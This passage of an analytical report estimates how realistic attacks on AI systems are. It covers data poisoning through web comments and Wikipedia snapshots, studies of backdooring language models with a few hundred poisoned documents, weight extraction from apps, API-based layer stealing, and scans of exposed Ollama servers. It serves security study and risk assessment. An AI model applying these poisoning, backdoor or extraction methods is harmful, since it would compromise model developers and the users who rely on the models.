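Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but their paper reports no change to the snapshots.

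### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so Graf and colleagues estimated how much text an attacker could get into a training set by posting comments on other people's pages elsewhere on the web. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with test text in saved copies of the pages and ran the copies through the software that prepared Dolma 3.

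The test text survived extraction on 71.9% of the pages. Three sets of filters followed: general rules about matters such as length and repetition (which 28.8% of pages passed), a check for English (40.4% of the remainder) and a quality score (47.1% of those still left). Together, the filters let through 5.5%. The overall estimate is therefore:

share of crawled pages = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

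The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues point out that even 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share, but the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, while Wikipedia's is a share of the documents that remain after filtering. Since the finished dataset contains fewer documents than the crawl, the comments' share of it would be higher than 0.13%.

This is also an upper limit, because it assumes the attacker posts on every page with comments. Some sites require a login or block automated posts, which a saved copy of the page may not show. The estimate depends on one set of filters, and large AI companies may use different crawlers and stricter filters.

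Outsiders can also buy advertisements to place text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that this did not work. The browser loads the advertisement separately, so its text is missing from the copy of the page that Common Crawl saves.

### How many altered documents does an attack need?

Researchers used to express the amount of training data an attacker must alter as a percentage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) altered 0.1% of the data for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the later stages, and altering 0.001% was enough for the simplest attack. If attacks needed a fixed percentage, larger training sets would be safer, because an attacker would have to write more text.

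*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether larger models trained on more text take more poisoned documents to backdoor. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

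The same 250 documents make up a much smaller percentage of a large corpus than of a small one. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so together they contained 420,000 tokens. The last row below shows how many documents of that length an attacker would need if the attack required poisoning 0.1% of the corpus.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the corpus | 12 billion | 260 billion |
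| 250 documents as a share of the corpus | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed to make up 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

Access to even a small share of the training data can therefore be enough for an attack. An outsider who can alter 0.01% of the larger corpus can place about 15,500 such documents in it, more than 60 times the number that sufficed. A survey that groups together everyone who takes less than 10% of their data from public sources therefore cannot separate safe systems from exposed ones. Grosse and colleagues criticize researchers for assuming that attackers can alter impractically large shares of the data. Their criticism applies to the older papers they reviewed, but not to an attack like this one.

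Graf and colleagues' estimate implies that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly selected pages to get 250 documents into the finished corpus. If the attacker tried only pages with comments, the number would fall to about 6,300, assuming every site accepted the post.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining persist after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

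Harder behaviours seem to need more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining data to try to make an AI agent run a harmful command when it met a trigger, and tested the agent after all the later training stages. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of test prompts. With 200 times as many documents, or 0.1% of the corpus, this rose to 20%. A different type of trigger reached 92.7% with the same 0.1%, so the amount needed depends on the trigger as well as the behaviour. The comparison with Souly and colleagues also depends on whether documents or tokens are counted. The 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens, so Hu and colleagues used ten times as many documents but only slightly more text.

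For an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, the percentage still counts. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. If ε is the poisoned share of the training data, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

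The constants C and a are fitted to the results and vary with model size and training length. If the clean corpus grows tenfold while the amount of poisoned text stays the same, ε falls to about a tenth and the damage shrinks by a factor of about 10^a. More clean data therefore protects against this kind of attack, even though it did little against Souly and colleagues' backdoor.

Poisoned text can also enter a training set and have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, their largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the difference fell to 2.6 points.

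### Attackers' share of devices in federated learning

In federated learning, a company trains a model on data it never collects. It sends the current model to users' devices, each device trains the model briefly on its own data, and the company averages the resulting changes. Google's keyboard app Gboard learns to predict the next word this way. Anyone who controls a participating device can influence the model, so the measure of access is the share of participating devices that an attacker controls.

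*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier papers on attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices used for training. Gboard had about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean 250 million phones. At the paper's price of about $25 for a cheap phone, buying them would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker could take over other people's phones instead, but would have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app.

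Shejwalkar and colleagues considered two more realistic attackers. One can only feed false data to the devices and controls at most 0.1% of them, which would be a million Gboard phones. The other has broken into the devices and can send back any changes they like, but controls at most 0.01% of them. Both limits come from earlier surveys of the field and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which gave them knowledge of real systems but also an interest in the result.

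They then simulated both attackers on three standard datasets of handwriting, photographs and shopping records. The table shows the model's accuracy when the company simply averages all the changes.

| Dataset | No attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | Full control of 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
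| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper calls simple averaging "highly robust", which fits the results for false data but not the ten-point loss of accuracy when an attacker controlled one device in 10,000. The description is especially hard to justify because the paper also states that deployed systems used only simple averaging. Defences that limit each device's influence were much more effective. With them, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when the attacker controlled 1% of devices.

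These limits do not apply to federated learning between organisations such as banks or hospitals, because there are at most 100 participants and a single dishonest one makes up at least 1% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that false data was ineffective in this setting, and argued that contracts and professionally maintained software make full control of a participant unlikely.

For phones, they also assumed that the company keeps out fake accounts. An attacker who could register millions of them would exceed the 0.1% limit without breaking into any phone.

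## How often can outsiders obtain the model itself?

In the 2023 survey, 7.7% of practitioners said that third parties could access their model's weights, which white-box evasion requires. That figure may leave out many models in phone apps, because a developer can regard the weights as private even though every user has downloaded them.

Outsiders can copy weights from an app or device, download the published model behind a product, steal the weights from a company, or find them on a misconfigured server. They can also work out some of the weights from the model's answers. Researchers have counted unprotected models in apps but have much less evidence on how often the other routes work.

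### Models inside Android apps

An app that runs a model on the phone has to include the weights or download them later. Anyone can unpack an Android app and look for the model file. Developers can encrypt the file, but the app usually has to decrypt it to run the model, so someone who controls the phone may find a readable copy in memory.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Their software unpacked each app, searched its code for the names of machine-learning frameworks, and looked for model files by name, folder and size. It then measured each file's entropy, which is how random its bytes look, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files look almost completely random, so the team classified models that scored about 7.99 or more as encrypted.

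Of the 1,468 apps found to contain models, 602 (41%) did not encrypt them. The share ranged from 34% on 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store, to 74% on Google Play. Since 360 Mobile Assistant supplied 77% of the apps with models, the overall figure mostly reflects that store.

In a test on 219 apps known to use machine learning, the software also missed 30, all of which used less common frameworks. Another 109 apps contained machine-learning code but no model, and Sun and colleagues concluded that these must download one after installation. They did not check whether those models were encrypted.

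For the encrypted models, the team ran apps on their own phones and searched the memory for decrypted copies. They tried 82 apps, got the machine-learning feature to run in 29, and copied the model from 18. That is 22% of the 82 apps and 62% of the 29, although the paper gives the second figure as 66%. Many of the failures were unrelated to encryption, such as apps that required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular region, which a local attacker might well have.

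Neither percentage applies to apps with encrypted models in general, because the team picked the Chinese apps partly for how widely other apps reused their models. This reuse means that one leaked model can affect many apps. Of the 866 apps that seemed to encrypt their models, 347 used one of the 18 models that the team had copied. The most widely shared encrypted model, which checks that a camera is looking at a live person, was in 81 apps.

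In *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the same software on about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards. They found about 16,500 models, or 3,000 after removing duplicates. The table compares the two studies.

| Study | What it counted | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 apps with models | 41% |
| Sun and colleagues | 6,522 models | 65% |
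| Nayan and colleagues | about 16,500 models | 49% |
| Nayan and colleagues | about 3,000 different models | 34% |

The 65% is calculated from the counts that Sun and colleagues report (4,254 of 6,522), which do not match their printed figure of 77%. Nayan and colleagues call their results consistent with the earlier study, but they compare percentages of models in their sample with percentages of apps in the earlier one. Counted by model, the unprotected share was 16 percentage points lower in the newer sample. This doesn't prove that protection improved, because the apps came from different stores and years. Nayan and colleagues also found that the unprotected share rose within their own sample between 2020 and 2023.

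They also tried to copy ten encrypted models from memory but got no complete, usable model. The reasons were similar to those in the earlier study and included apps that required a bank account or would not run with the team's tools, so the result is weak evidence that encryption works.

Later papers rely on these studies and sometimes overstate their findings. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) says Nayan and colleagues extracted 16,500 models, but they found that many, and only about 8,000 were unprotected. *NeuroDeX* (2025) repeats the 66% figure for encrypted apps without mentioning that it was measured on 29 apps.

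### System models and language models on devices

The newest count covers models that Apple builds into its operating systems for tasks such as filtering text messages and predicting when to finish charging a battery. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from six sets of system software and two devices, one of them virtual. Their software sampled the stored weights, checked whether the bytes formed plausible numbers, and found readable weights in 368 files, or 32%.

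The remaining 68% were not necessarily protected. The team found no encryption in any of the formats Apple used, and they could read some of the other files with format-specific tools. But 43 of the 281 blocks of weights that passed the test did so only because every number in the sample was the same, which is weaker evidence that they contain learned weights. The total also counts copies of a model on different devices separately. For example, all 22 files in one format on the iPad were identical to files on the iPhone. The 32% is a share of files, so the share of distinct models could be higher or lower.

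An attacker can read these weights using only system software that Apple distributes publicly, but altering them on a device is much harder. Agyemang and colleagues reversed one model's prediction for seven of eight test inputs by changing 16 bytes, but they first had to jailbreak the virtual device (remove the operating system's restrictions). An attacker would need similar control over a victim's phone. *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that many attacks on such models depend on strong assumptions about how the model is deployed.

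Outsiders can also read a Google model that serves a security purpose. Google's SafetyCore service detects nudity in images on Android phones, and Google Messages uses it to blur nude images. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) recovered the model from the service's downloaded files without having to search the phone's memory.

Nobody appears to have counted how many apps contain language models, but some companies now put proprietary ones on users' devices. Apple (2025) describes a language model with about 3 billion parameters that runs on its devices. Chrome downloads a file of several gigabytes, named weights.bin, to desktop computers by default, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). The file contains Gemini Nano, a small version of Google's language model. The download starts when software first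 calls a browser feature that needs the model (Google, *Model management in Chrome*, 2025).

On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called wave-on-discord offers a copy of Gemini Nano taken from Chrome (*gemini nano extracted from chrome*) and notes that it runs in Google's MediaPipe software. The copy could be older than the version Chrome now downloads.

Other developers use language models whose weights are already public. *Less Is More* (2026) describes an Android game that offers players Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Anyone who knows this can download the model from Google without unpacking the game. A study that counts readable files would count the game's model and Gemini Nano the same way, although only Gemini Nano's weights were meant to stay private.

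### Products built on published models

Almost half of the practitioners in the 2023 survey fine-tuned a third party's model. If that base model is public, an outsider who identifies it knows the architecture and has a good approximation of the private weights, because fine-tuning usually changes the base model's weights only slightly. They can use the base model as the substitute in black-box evasion, or as a starting point for recovering the private weights.

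Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show how much the base model can help. They studied systems that protect a model on a user's device with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the device's owner cannot read. This area is too small and slow to run a whole language model, so it hands most of the calculation to the ordinary graphics chip, along with a disguised version of the weights. A simple disguise of a weight matrix W is:

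W′ = W × Π × D

Here Π shuffles the columns of W, and D multiplies each column by a secret number. Neither step changes the direction of a column, so the columns still resemble those of the public base model, which helps an attacker undo the disguise. Other schemes add numbers to the weights, but Zhou and colleagues found that much of the resemblance remains.

The attacker in their study controls the device, records the disguised weights and queries the model for labelled data, typically under 1% of the size of the original training set. With these, the attacker could build a substitute that performed about as well as the private model, though the attack did not recover every weight exactly. The team tested four models, including two language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but no commercial products. They also designed a stronger disguise that reduced the substitute's accuracy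 to about what an attacker could achieve through queries alone, but they did not test that disguise against an attack adapted to it.

Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker can find the right base model with standard fingerprinting techniques. An investigator can compare a product's weights with those of public models or, if the weights aren't readable, compare its answers with those of candidate models. *NeuroDeX* mentions a study that compared models in Android apps with those in TensorFlow Hub, a public library, and used the matches to design attacks. These methods can identify the base model of an individual product, but nobody appears to have measured for what share of commercial products they work.

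### Recovering part of a model from its answers

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can still reveal some of them through its answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which Carlini co-wrote, targets the last layer of a language model. For a prompt p, the model's output is:

f(p) = softmax(W × g(p))

The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of h numbers, g(p). The last layer, W, converts this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The attacker starts with no knowledge of the weights and has only the access that the provider sells to customers.

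"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, up to a linear transformation that the models' answers cannot reveal. The attack also showed that h, the length of the vectors fed into that layer, was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The researchers found h for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo too, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

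All the earlier layers remained secret, so the researchers could not run a copy of any of these models or compute the gradients for a white-box attack. The result still matters for surveys that ask whether outsiders can access "the model", because a provider could truthfully answer no even if customers could recover one of the model's layers. What customers can recover depends on how much detail the provider returns, such as the probabilities of several possible tokens, and providers can change this at any time.

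### Stolen weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, is the best-known study of weight theft. It lists 38 possible ways to steal a model's weights. These fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code and using stolen credentials, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The RAND team estimated how feasible each method would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to a page also titled *Securing AI Model Weights* from Irregular, a security company run by a co-author. The team also defined five levels of security for companies to aim for.

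These estimates help a company decide what to defend against, but they don't measure how often thieves succeed. A method can be feasible for a state that has never used it against an AI company. A later RAND report lists 44 methods of stealing algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build a model. These insights are harder to protect than weights because more people and systems hold them, so the higher number does not mean that weights have become easier to steal.

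In 2026, intruders accessed incomplete model weights belonging to customers of Fireworks AI, an American startup, according to Lin (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險* ("Beware of AI Security Risks"). The company discovered on 6 October that someone had used its internal credentials without permission. On 24 October, hackers entered its development machines through a breach at one of its cloud suppliers. On 10 November, the company confirmed that intruders had accessed the weights and some customers' datasets. Incomplete weights may not be enough to run a model, and Lin does not say whether the intruders kept copies.

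The attackers may not have been trying to obtain models. Lin links the incident to "LLMjacking", in which criminals resell unauthorised access to language models. These criminals profit from running models at someone else's expense and do not need to take the weights.

No one can calculate the rate of theft, because there is no count of the companies that hold private weights and no reliable count of thefts among them. Even an affected company may not know of a theft at first. When Fireworks AI first notified its customers in October, it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets.

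## What do internet scans find open to anyone?

Many people and companies run language models on their own servers, and some of those servers answer anyone who finds the address. Researchers can count these open servers by scanning the internet, which, unlike a survey, doesn't depend on owners knowing what outsiders can reach. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) found 320,102 services that run or support language models, and their data imply that about 133,000 of them responded without a login. But counts vary enormously, ranging from about 1,100 to about 300,000 servers for Ollama, the most common program.

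### How a scan becomes a number

A researcher first chooses which software to look for. Hou and colleagues chose 15 programs, including engines that run models, chat pages that people open in a browser, and tools for developers. Ollama lets people download published models and run them on their own machines. A new installation accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, according to Ollama's documentation, which Cornelißen (2026) cites in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* ("Open Ollama Servers Often Carry Strangers' Traces"). Hou and colleagues write that Ollama is open to the internet by default, but the owner has to change this setting first. The server is then open to everyone, because Ollama does not ask for a password.

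Researchers then need a fingerprint for each program, a feature that identifies it from outside. Programs on a server listen at numbered ports, and Ollama normally uses port 11434, where it returns the text "Ollama is running". Other fingerprints are weaker. For the chat program Jan, Hou and colleagues searched for "Jan" in the titles of pages on port 3000, which could match unrelated pages. Their list also includes FastAPI and Jupyter Notebook, which many people use for work unrelated to language models.

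The researcher enters the fingerprint in an index such as FOFA, Shodan or Censys. The companies behind these indexes contact addresses across the internet, store the replies and let customers search them. The search lists services visible from the internet, but these may still require a login.

To find out which services are open, researchers send requests without a password, usually to a sample of the services. Hou and colleagues took 158 endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts a particular kind of request, from the software's documentation. To get a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, they needed to sample 384 of the 155,423 Ollama services and 36 of the 39 services running another program.

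Finally, the researcher classifies the replies. Web servers send a status code with each reply, such as 200 for success, 401 or 403 for a refusal, and 404 when nothing is at that address. Errors are replies too, so the result depends on which replies the researcher counts as access.

### Ollama's share of the open services

Hou and colleagues report response rates for 13 of the 15 programs, but no overall rate. To estimate one, multiply each program's response rate by the number of its services in the index:

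open services ≈ sum over all programs of (services found × services that answered ÷ services probed)

For Ollama, this gives 155,423 × 309 ÷ 384, or about 125,100.

| Program | Services found | Probed | Answered | Estimated open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 309 | 125,100 |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 381 | 2 | 200 |
| Jan | 28,445 | 380 | 5 | 400 |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 53 | 3,400 |
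| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 375 | 42 | 1,700 |
| Gradio | 9,729 | 370 | 60 | 1,600 |
| Seven others | 41,221 | 1,977 | 92 | 800 |
| Total | 311,810 | 4,246 | 563 | 133,200 |

The total is 43% of the services found for these programs, and Ollama accounts for 94% of it. Only about 5% of the other 12 programs' services were open. Without the weighting, the overall rate would be 13% (563 of 4,246), because Ollama makes up half of the services found but only 9% of those probed.

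The estimate for Ollama has a sampling error of about plus or minus 6,000. The error is proportionally much larger for programs with very few replies. For example, two replies from 381 Open WebUI services are consistent with a total of anywhere from about 25 to 700 open ones. The low rate seems reliable, because *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr's investigation for the security company Intruder, found only 24 open installations among more than 12,000.

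An open service does not necessarily let a stranger use a model. Of the 384 Ollama services, 289 listed their models and 220 (57%) responded to a request to generate text, which projects to about 89,000 services. When Hou and colleagues later classify risks, they count only about 45%, or about 70,000, as able to generate sensitive content. They do not explain the difference, but some of the 220 responses may have been error messages.

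Hou and colleagues also report that only nine Ollama services gave their version number, which is hard to believe. Ollama requires no login for any of these requests, so a server that lists its models should normally give its version too. The team attributes the low figure to better protection, but it may come from how they sent requests or sorted replies, or from servers that only imitate Ollama.

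### Why counts of Ollama servers differ

Several security companies and a blogger have also counted Ollama servers. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* and insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) both used Shodan. Censys used its own scans for *Ollama Drama* (2025) and worked with the security company SentinelOne on SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026). Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a warning about a flaw in Ollama, gives a total but no method. Cornelißen reports a scan by the security company Rapid7. Marr started by searching public records of website names for names beginning with words such as "ai" or "llm".

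| Source | Date | What it counted | Ollama servers | Answered a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Services in FOFA | 155,423 | 57% of a sample |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | All hosts seen in that time | 175,108 | – |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Servers in Shodan, mainly on the default port | 1,139 | 214 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Hosts on one day, any port | 21,100 | about 1,500 |
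| Marr | after September 2025 | Servers with AI-related names | over 5,200 | 1,652 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Hosts that Shodan labels as Ollama | over 25,000 | – |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Not stated | about 300,000 | – |
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7 | November 2026 | Open servers | 7,675 | – |

A count that runs for months finds many more hosts than are visible on any one day. SentinelLABS recorded 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. Every host visible on a given day produces at least one observation, so an average day had at most 24,700 visible hosts, a seventh of all the hosts found over the full period. This fits the 21,100 hosts that Censys found on one day in September 2025.

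Of the hosts in the SentinelLABS data, 36% appeared only once. Another 13% appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of all observations. Some of the brief appearances may be people trying out the software, but others may come from changing addresses. Many internet providers periodically change home customers' addresses, and 56% of the hosts were on networks of the type that includes home internet providers. If a scan identifies machines by their address, a home computer that gets a new one every week could count as about 42 hosts over the study period.

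The count also depends on the index and fingerprint used. Cisco and Censys published their counts in the same month, yet Censys found almost 19 times as many servers. Cisco searched Shodan for the word "Ollama" on port 11434, while more than a quarter of the installations that Censys found used other ports. The difference in ports explains only a small part of the gap, and the rest presumably depends on what Shodan had indexed and recognised by then.

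Differences in search method undermine insecurestack's conclusion that exposure has risen sharply, even allowing for improvements in Shodan. It compares Cisco's 1,139 servers with its own count of over 25,000 seven months later, but Cisco searched by a port and a keyword, whereas insecurestack searched by Shodan's product label. Censys had already found 21,100 hosts in the month of Cisco's count. An increase from 21,100 to 25,000 would be 18%, and even that figure compares counts from two different indexes.

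Hou and colleagues' count of 155,423 is harder to reconcile with these figures. Censys counted hosts, but they counted services, so one machine can appear several times under different names. Old entries for servers that have gone offline probably don't explain the gap, because 80% of the sample responded. Hou and colleagues also found just over 32,000 services without encryption on port 11434, which is much closer to the Censys count. Ollama does not encrypt connections itself, so nearly all ordinary Ollama servers on that port should be in this group.

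Fewer servers answered an actual prompt, and the most that any of these teams reports is Marr's 1,652. Marr sees an upward trend from Cisco's 18% to the 31% of servers that answered Marr, but Marr sent prompts only to servers that listed a model, while Cisco's percentage includes servers with no model. A server that lists its models without a password is already open, so those that didn't answer Marr were not necessarily protected and may, for example, have been too slow.

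The Censys count of about 1,500 servers is probably the best minimum for a single day. The company searched all ports, tried every model that each server listed, and counted only servers that replied with text. It also removed suspected honeypots before sending any prompts.

### Decoys and duplicates

More than half of the 21,100 hosts that Censys found were in one Amazon network, and over 70% of the hosts there ran at least 49 services. At Hetzner, the next largest hosting company, no host ran more than 26. Running a language model doesn't require 49 services, but a honeypot may imitate many programs to attract more attackers. Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

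This rule misses decoys that imitate a single program. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 of them, built to look like open installations of Ollama or two similar programs. The rule could also remove genuine machines that many customers share. SentinelLABS does not mention removing decoys. Decoys could make up a larger share of the persistent hosts than of the total, because their owners have reason to keep them online for months.

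Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one domain name on only two addresses, and thousands more under each of two other domains. They suggest that owners used ready-made installation packages, but the services are more likely to be decoys or servers that give the same reply to every request, because nobody needs about 3,100 language-model services at one address. Removing the 6,206 would lower the total by only 2%. The counts for individual programs could change more, because the services under these three domains included many installations of Jan, ComfyUI and vLLM.

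### Agent and tool servers in 2026

Recent scans also cover software that connects models to other programs. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys counted 267,915 servers with AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than in October 2025. Of these, 113,926 ran n8n, which automates work across services such as Slack and Google Drive. OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts as a personal assistant, was the next most common, on fewer than half as many servers.

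In the same Censys study, the number of exposed industrial control systems rose by only 4% (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). The growth in AI software is therefore unlikely to be just a result of Censys finding more systems of every kind. However, the total depends on what counts as AI. Without n8n, which began as a general automation tool, the July figure would be about 154,000.

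n8n stores the credentials it uses to reach other services, so a break-in can expose far more than the server itself. Censys could read the version number on 89% of the n8n servers, and 76% of those ran a version with at least one critical flaw. That is at least two-thirds of all the n8n servers it found. But these servers are visible rather than open, and Censys cautions that exposure alone does not prove that a system is vulnerable.

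Marr tested whether servers running two similar tools, Flowise and Langflow, required a login. About 3% of the Flowise servers (92 of more than 2,650) and 8% of the Langflow servers (25 of more than 300) did not. One open Flowise server hid the values of its saved credentials from visitors, but an attacker could still have used the tools connected to it, some of which could write files and run code.

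*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an "HTTP authentication gate". The other 98% were not necessarily open, because programs such as Open WebUI show visitors their own login page, which a check for this kind of gate could miss.

### What an open server gives an attacker

Anyone who finds an open Ollama server can send prompts to its models and read the answers. This rarely gives them access to private weights, because most of the models are public. The most common families in the SentinelLABS data were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which anyone can download. But Cisco found some rare model names that seemed to belong to customised models. Marr found 518 models that passed requests on to well-known commercial ones, so a stranger could run up the owner's bill.

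Outsiders can also download new models to the server, delete existing ones, or create a model with their own instructions. An attacker could replace the owner's model with a backdoored copy, which requires a kind of access that the 2023 survey did not cover.

Rapid7's scan on 10 November 2026 suggests that outsiders often use this access. Cornelißen reports that the scan found signs of outsiders in the model lists of 4,209 of the 7,675 open servers (55%). The lists on 3,091 servers contained markers such as "verif_sys", and those on 1,817 contained models loaded from a bare numerical address. Some of the markers may come from people who were only testing whether they could write to the server, so the 55% does not measure harm.

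Letting outsiders add models can also expose other people's conversations. Cyera found that an outsider could upload a malformed model file, have Ollama build a model from it, and send the result to their own server. Because of a flaw in how Ollama read the file, the result could contain other users' prompts and secret keys from the Ollama server's memory. Ollama has since released a fix.

SentinelLABS may overstate another danger. It reports that 48% of hosts advertise "tool-calling" and concludes that these hosts can run functions and reach other systems. In Ollama, this label means that the model can write a request for a tool in a standard format. The program that sent the prompt has to carry out the request, so the label does not show that the host has any tools connected.

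### Unknown owners and unseen systems

The risk also depends on who owns a server, which scans often can't determine. For between 16% and 19% of the SentinelLABS hosts, even the network they were on was unclassified. insecurestack notes that an outsider can't tell a student's side project from a server that processes customer data for a regulated company. Most of the models that Censys found running were 10 gigabytes or smaller, which many home computers can handle. The owner may even be an attacker. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet, found about 4,200 exposed AI hacking tools (Abdullahi, 2026, *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances*).

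Scans also can't count closed systems. The 43% from Hou and colleagues' data is the share of visible services that are open, and a server behind a firewall is not visible. The 21,100 Ollama hosts that Censys found would be about 2% of installations if a million people ran the program, and 0.2% if ten million did. Cyera mentions 100 million downloads from one popular site, but one user can download the program many times. A scan therefore can't confirm or refute the 2023 survey's finding that between a third and half of the respondents' models were closed to outside queries. It would also miss most of the systems in that survey, such as a bank's fraud detector, because they don't run on any of the programs that scans look for.

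The number of exposed systems a scan finds depends on which addresses it covers. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) used a similar fingerprint to look for Ollama on devices at the edge of networks that use IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. It confirmed only one exposed installation, because most of these devices were routers, which rarely run language models.

### The ethics of probing

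Searching an index does not affect anyone's server, but testing whether a server is open means using it without the owner's permission. Cisco's researchers chose Shodan to avoid the risks of scanning other people's systems directly, yet they sent test requests to every server they found. Censys asked models for their purpose and instructions. Marr sent only the word "Hello", but some replies still revealed that a server handled sensitive medical data, and Marr decided not to explore further. Even a short prompt uses the owner's electricity, and may cost them money if the server passes it to a commercial model.

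The teams also differed in what they disclosed and to whom. Cisco withheld addresses and any model names that could identify an owner. Hou and colleagues printed the domain names with the most services. Marr reported serious problems to the owners where possible, which requires knowing who they are.

Hou and colleagues state that they sent only "non-destructive, read-only API requests", but some of the endpoints they tested download, create, copy or delete models. They report that 256 of the 384 Ollama services responded at the download endpoint and 109 (28%) at the deletion endpoint. They do not say what requests they sent to either endpoint.

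A request to delete a model has to name the model. If the team named a real one, an open server would have deleted it, so the request was not read-only. If they left out the name, invented one or used the wrong type of request, the server could only return an error. The second case is more likely, given their ethics statement, but then the 28% does not measure how many servers would let a stranger delete a model.

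Hou and colleagues take the low rate as a sign that some owners had restricted these functions. But Ollama accepts deletions from anyone who can reach it, unless the owner has put something in front of it that blocks them. insecurestack confirmed this by deleting a model from its own server. So the share of services that would have allowed deletion is probably closer to the 75% that listed their models.

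## How many queries do attackers get to make?

An open server may answer unlimited prompts from anyone, but companies that sell access to a model can set limits and ban customers. Attackers have still made very large numbers of queries to such models. In September 2026, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with its language model Claude to Alibaba. By contrast, someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a social network's filter might lose their account after about 20 attempts.

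Practitioners in the 2023 survey gave a single number for how many outputs a third party could query. An attacker's actual total depends on the limit per account, the number of accounts they can open, and how many queries they make before the provider detects and stops them. How useful those queries are also depends on how much information each answer contains.

### Accounts and exchanges in reported campaigns

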